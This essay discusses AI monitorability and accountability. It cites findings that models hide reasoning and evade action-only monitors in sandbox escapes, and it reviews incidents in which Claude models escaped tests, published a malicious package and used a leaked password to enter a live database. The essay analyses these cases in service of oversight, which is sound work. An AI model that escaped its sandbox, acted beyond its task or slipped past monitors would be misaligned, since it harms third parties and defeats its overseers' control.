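More recent models give reviewers less to read. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor these systems are weakening. Some are doing so faster than the institute had expected, according to Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the warning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026),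 gives figures from three of the tests:

- *Solving problems without writing anything down.* GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the limit was about six minutes.
- *Leaving things out on request.* Recent models were better at keeping a given subject out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI didn't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.
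- *Avoiding a monitor that sees only actions.* In the weakest of several simulated sandboxes, 45% of the escapes that Claude Mythos 5.2 attempted succeeded without an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models.

The last figure comes from a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards off. It refused to attempt an escape in 64% of its runs, so undetected escapes would make up about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. Still, a log of actions doesn't fully solve the problem of unreliable reasons, because whoever reads the log can miss what the actions achieve together.

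O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that developers shouldn't give up the ability to scrutinise their models to make them more capable. Courts and review boards often ask what someone knew and intended, and with an AI agent, much of the evidence is text the agent wrote itself.

### Reviewing the 2026 cybersecurity incidents

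Anthropic had to answer that question in 2026, when several of its models broke into real organisations' systems during tests, and it changed its answer within about six weeks.

In the tests, a model tries to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional company's network. The model was told it had no internet access, but a mistake in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open. Anthropic first reported three incidents on 30 July, after a search of 141,006 test runs. In the most serious one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, apparently all belonging to security firms that scan new packages. One of these systems leaked a password, which the model used to enter that firm's live database.

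In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It said the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they thought the targets were part of the exercise, as they repeatedly stated in their reasoning. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, withdrew that explanation and said the company had been wrong to sound so sure of the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

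Unlike any police board, the reviewers had transcripts of every command, every result and all the written reasoning. For Mythos 5, these covered 1,881 actions. The reviewers could also stop the run at any point and question the model, or change one fact and let the run continue from there.

| What the reviewers did | What happened |
|---|---|
| Showed each result to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the rest of the run | The copies judged that 79% came from real systems. During the run, the model's reasoning had clearly said so about 1% of the time. |
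| Added signs that the internet was real, just before the model committed to the upload | The share of replays that mentioned this possibility rose from about 11% to 88%. The share that acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%. |
| Stated outright that the target was on the public internet | No replay uploaded the package by the original route, though 22% looked for a simulated way to do it. |
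| Told the model that its answer was a private note | It acknowledged possible real harm 27% of the time, up from 13%. |

The second test is the strongest evidence against the July explanation. If the model went ahead because it thought nothing was real, doubting that should have made it hold back, and it didn't. The third test shows that the model's beliefs had some influence on its actions, but only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had read the evidence in a biased way and pursued its task recklessly. It found no sign of coordination with other agents, hidden goals or attempts to conceal evidence in any of the incidents.

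That conclusion seems sound, with some reservations. AI models did much of the classifying, and the reviewers couldn't check all of it by hand. The replays also started partway through runs that had already gone wrong. Anthropic adds that, in practice, it trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience with them. That preference is odd here, since the written reasoning was itself in doubt.

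Anthropic also tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact. It caught the other incidents but would have missed the Mythos 5 one, because the same reasoning led it to conclude that no real harm was taking place. The classifiers in auto mode, which do not receive the agent's explanations, would have blocked two of the three main incidents, and a new set of monitors that block actions as they happen caught this behaviour reliably. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports on research that also suggests monitoring can fail when an AI's reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong.

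In one experiment, the reviewers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. A form that restates the agent's limits may therefore help somewhat if it appears right before each severe step, and much less if the agent fills it in at the start. However, the reminder was a message from the user, and nobody has shown that a form would work as well.

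### Who checked Anthropic's account

Anthropic was reviewing its own product, so it signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR gets eight weeks, with an option to extend, and wide access to transcripts. It can also talk to employees, who may share confidential information. METR doesn't appear to have published its findings by early December. Anthropic also released the Mythos 5 transcript so that anyone could repeat the analysis.

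The terms of such a review can limit what the reviewers see and what they publish. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic did neither, but METR had worked only from Anthropic's own report. A police board with those terms would see only the officer's statement, and the officer could block or redact the board's findings.

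METR's involvement helped before its investigation produced any results. While collecting transcripts to give METR, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. It used simple signs of internet access to select 9.2 million for Claude to read, and found nothing else as serious.

AISI had its own incident during a cybersecurity test for which it had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond its task in ways that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) alongside an independent report from AISI. Having both reviews is closer to good practice than having only the developer's, though AISI had set up the test and so had its own decisions to defend.

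### Learning from the records

An organisation learns more if it also records the times when nothing went wrong. Dallas officers report when they draw their guns, so *What Factors Influence an Officer's Decision to Shoot* could compare 207 shootings with 1,702 incidents in which officers drew but did not shoot. The best predictors of a shooting were whether the suspect was armed and whether an officer was injured. Records of shootings alone couldn't have shown this. The Dallas records still leave out everyone an officer chose not to draw on. For an agent, the equivalent records are commands that a check blocked and severe steps that the agent considered and dropped, which software can store at almost no cost.

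A lesson also spreads faster among agents because a correction to a model reaches every copy, while a hospital has to teach every nurse, including new hires.

The 2026 incidents show the current limits of this approach. Anthropic added tests based on what had happened. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, that model took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, which is a large improvement but still a bad result. Anthropic also couldn't find a single cause in its training, and a developer has to know what to correct before it can correct every copy of a model.

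Changing the surroundings was quicker. Anthropic isolated its test environments better and set new requirements for outside partners (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests. It tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests before resuming most of them in the autumn (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

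Complete logs help only if someone reads them. The January incident went unnoticed in Anthropic's files for about seven months. A reporting deadline like the one for hospital deaths would not have helped, because that deadline starts only when the hospital learns of the death, and a death on a ward is hard to overlook. An organisation running agents needs automatic reports of certain events, such as any connection to an outside system during a closed test. It should also keep the log where the agent can't edit it.

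### A record for one step

Besanson argues that an auditor should be able to tell from an agent's log, for every action, which rules applied, where the system checked them, what the result was and how the system responded. Adding the hospital's questions about alternatives and response gives a record like the one below. In this invented example, the agent on the shared server has asked the administrator to identify the old folder's owner, who has agreed to let the agent move it. The software saves every row up to and including the agent's reason before the command runs, so that the outcome can't influence those entries.

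| Field | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Run | Model version, run number, 14:32 | Harness |
| Step | Move one folder (212 GB) to slower storage; exact command attached | Harness |
| Task and limits | "Free up space"; approved plan excludes other people's files | Engineer |
| Situation | 1,000 GB disk, 94% full | Operating system |
| Milder steps tried | Cleared temporary files (9 GB); compressed logs (4 GB) | Harness |
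| Person affected | Folder's owner, from account records | Administrator |
| Rule check | Outside the plan, so needs separate approval | Automated check |
| Approval | This folder only, until 18:00 | Owner |
| Agent's reason | Largest unused item; milder steps freed too little | Agent, unverified |
| Result | Disk 73% full; folder opens in its new location | Operating system |
| How to undo it | Move the folder back; original path saved | Harness |
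| Notice and review | Owner notified at 14:35; administrator reviews any complaint | Harness |

Only one of the twelve entries depends on the agent's own account. A reviewer who doubts that entry can ignore it and still judge from the other eleven whether the agent should have moved the folder.
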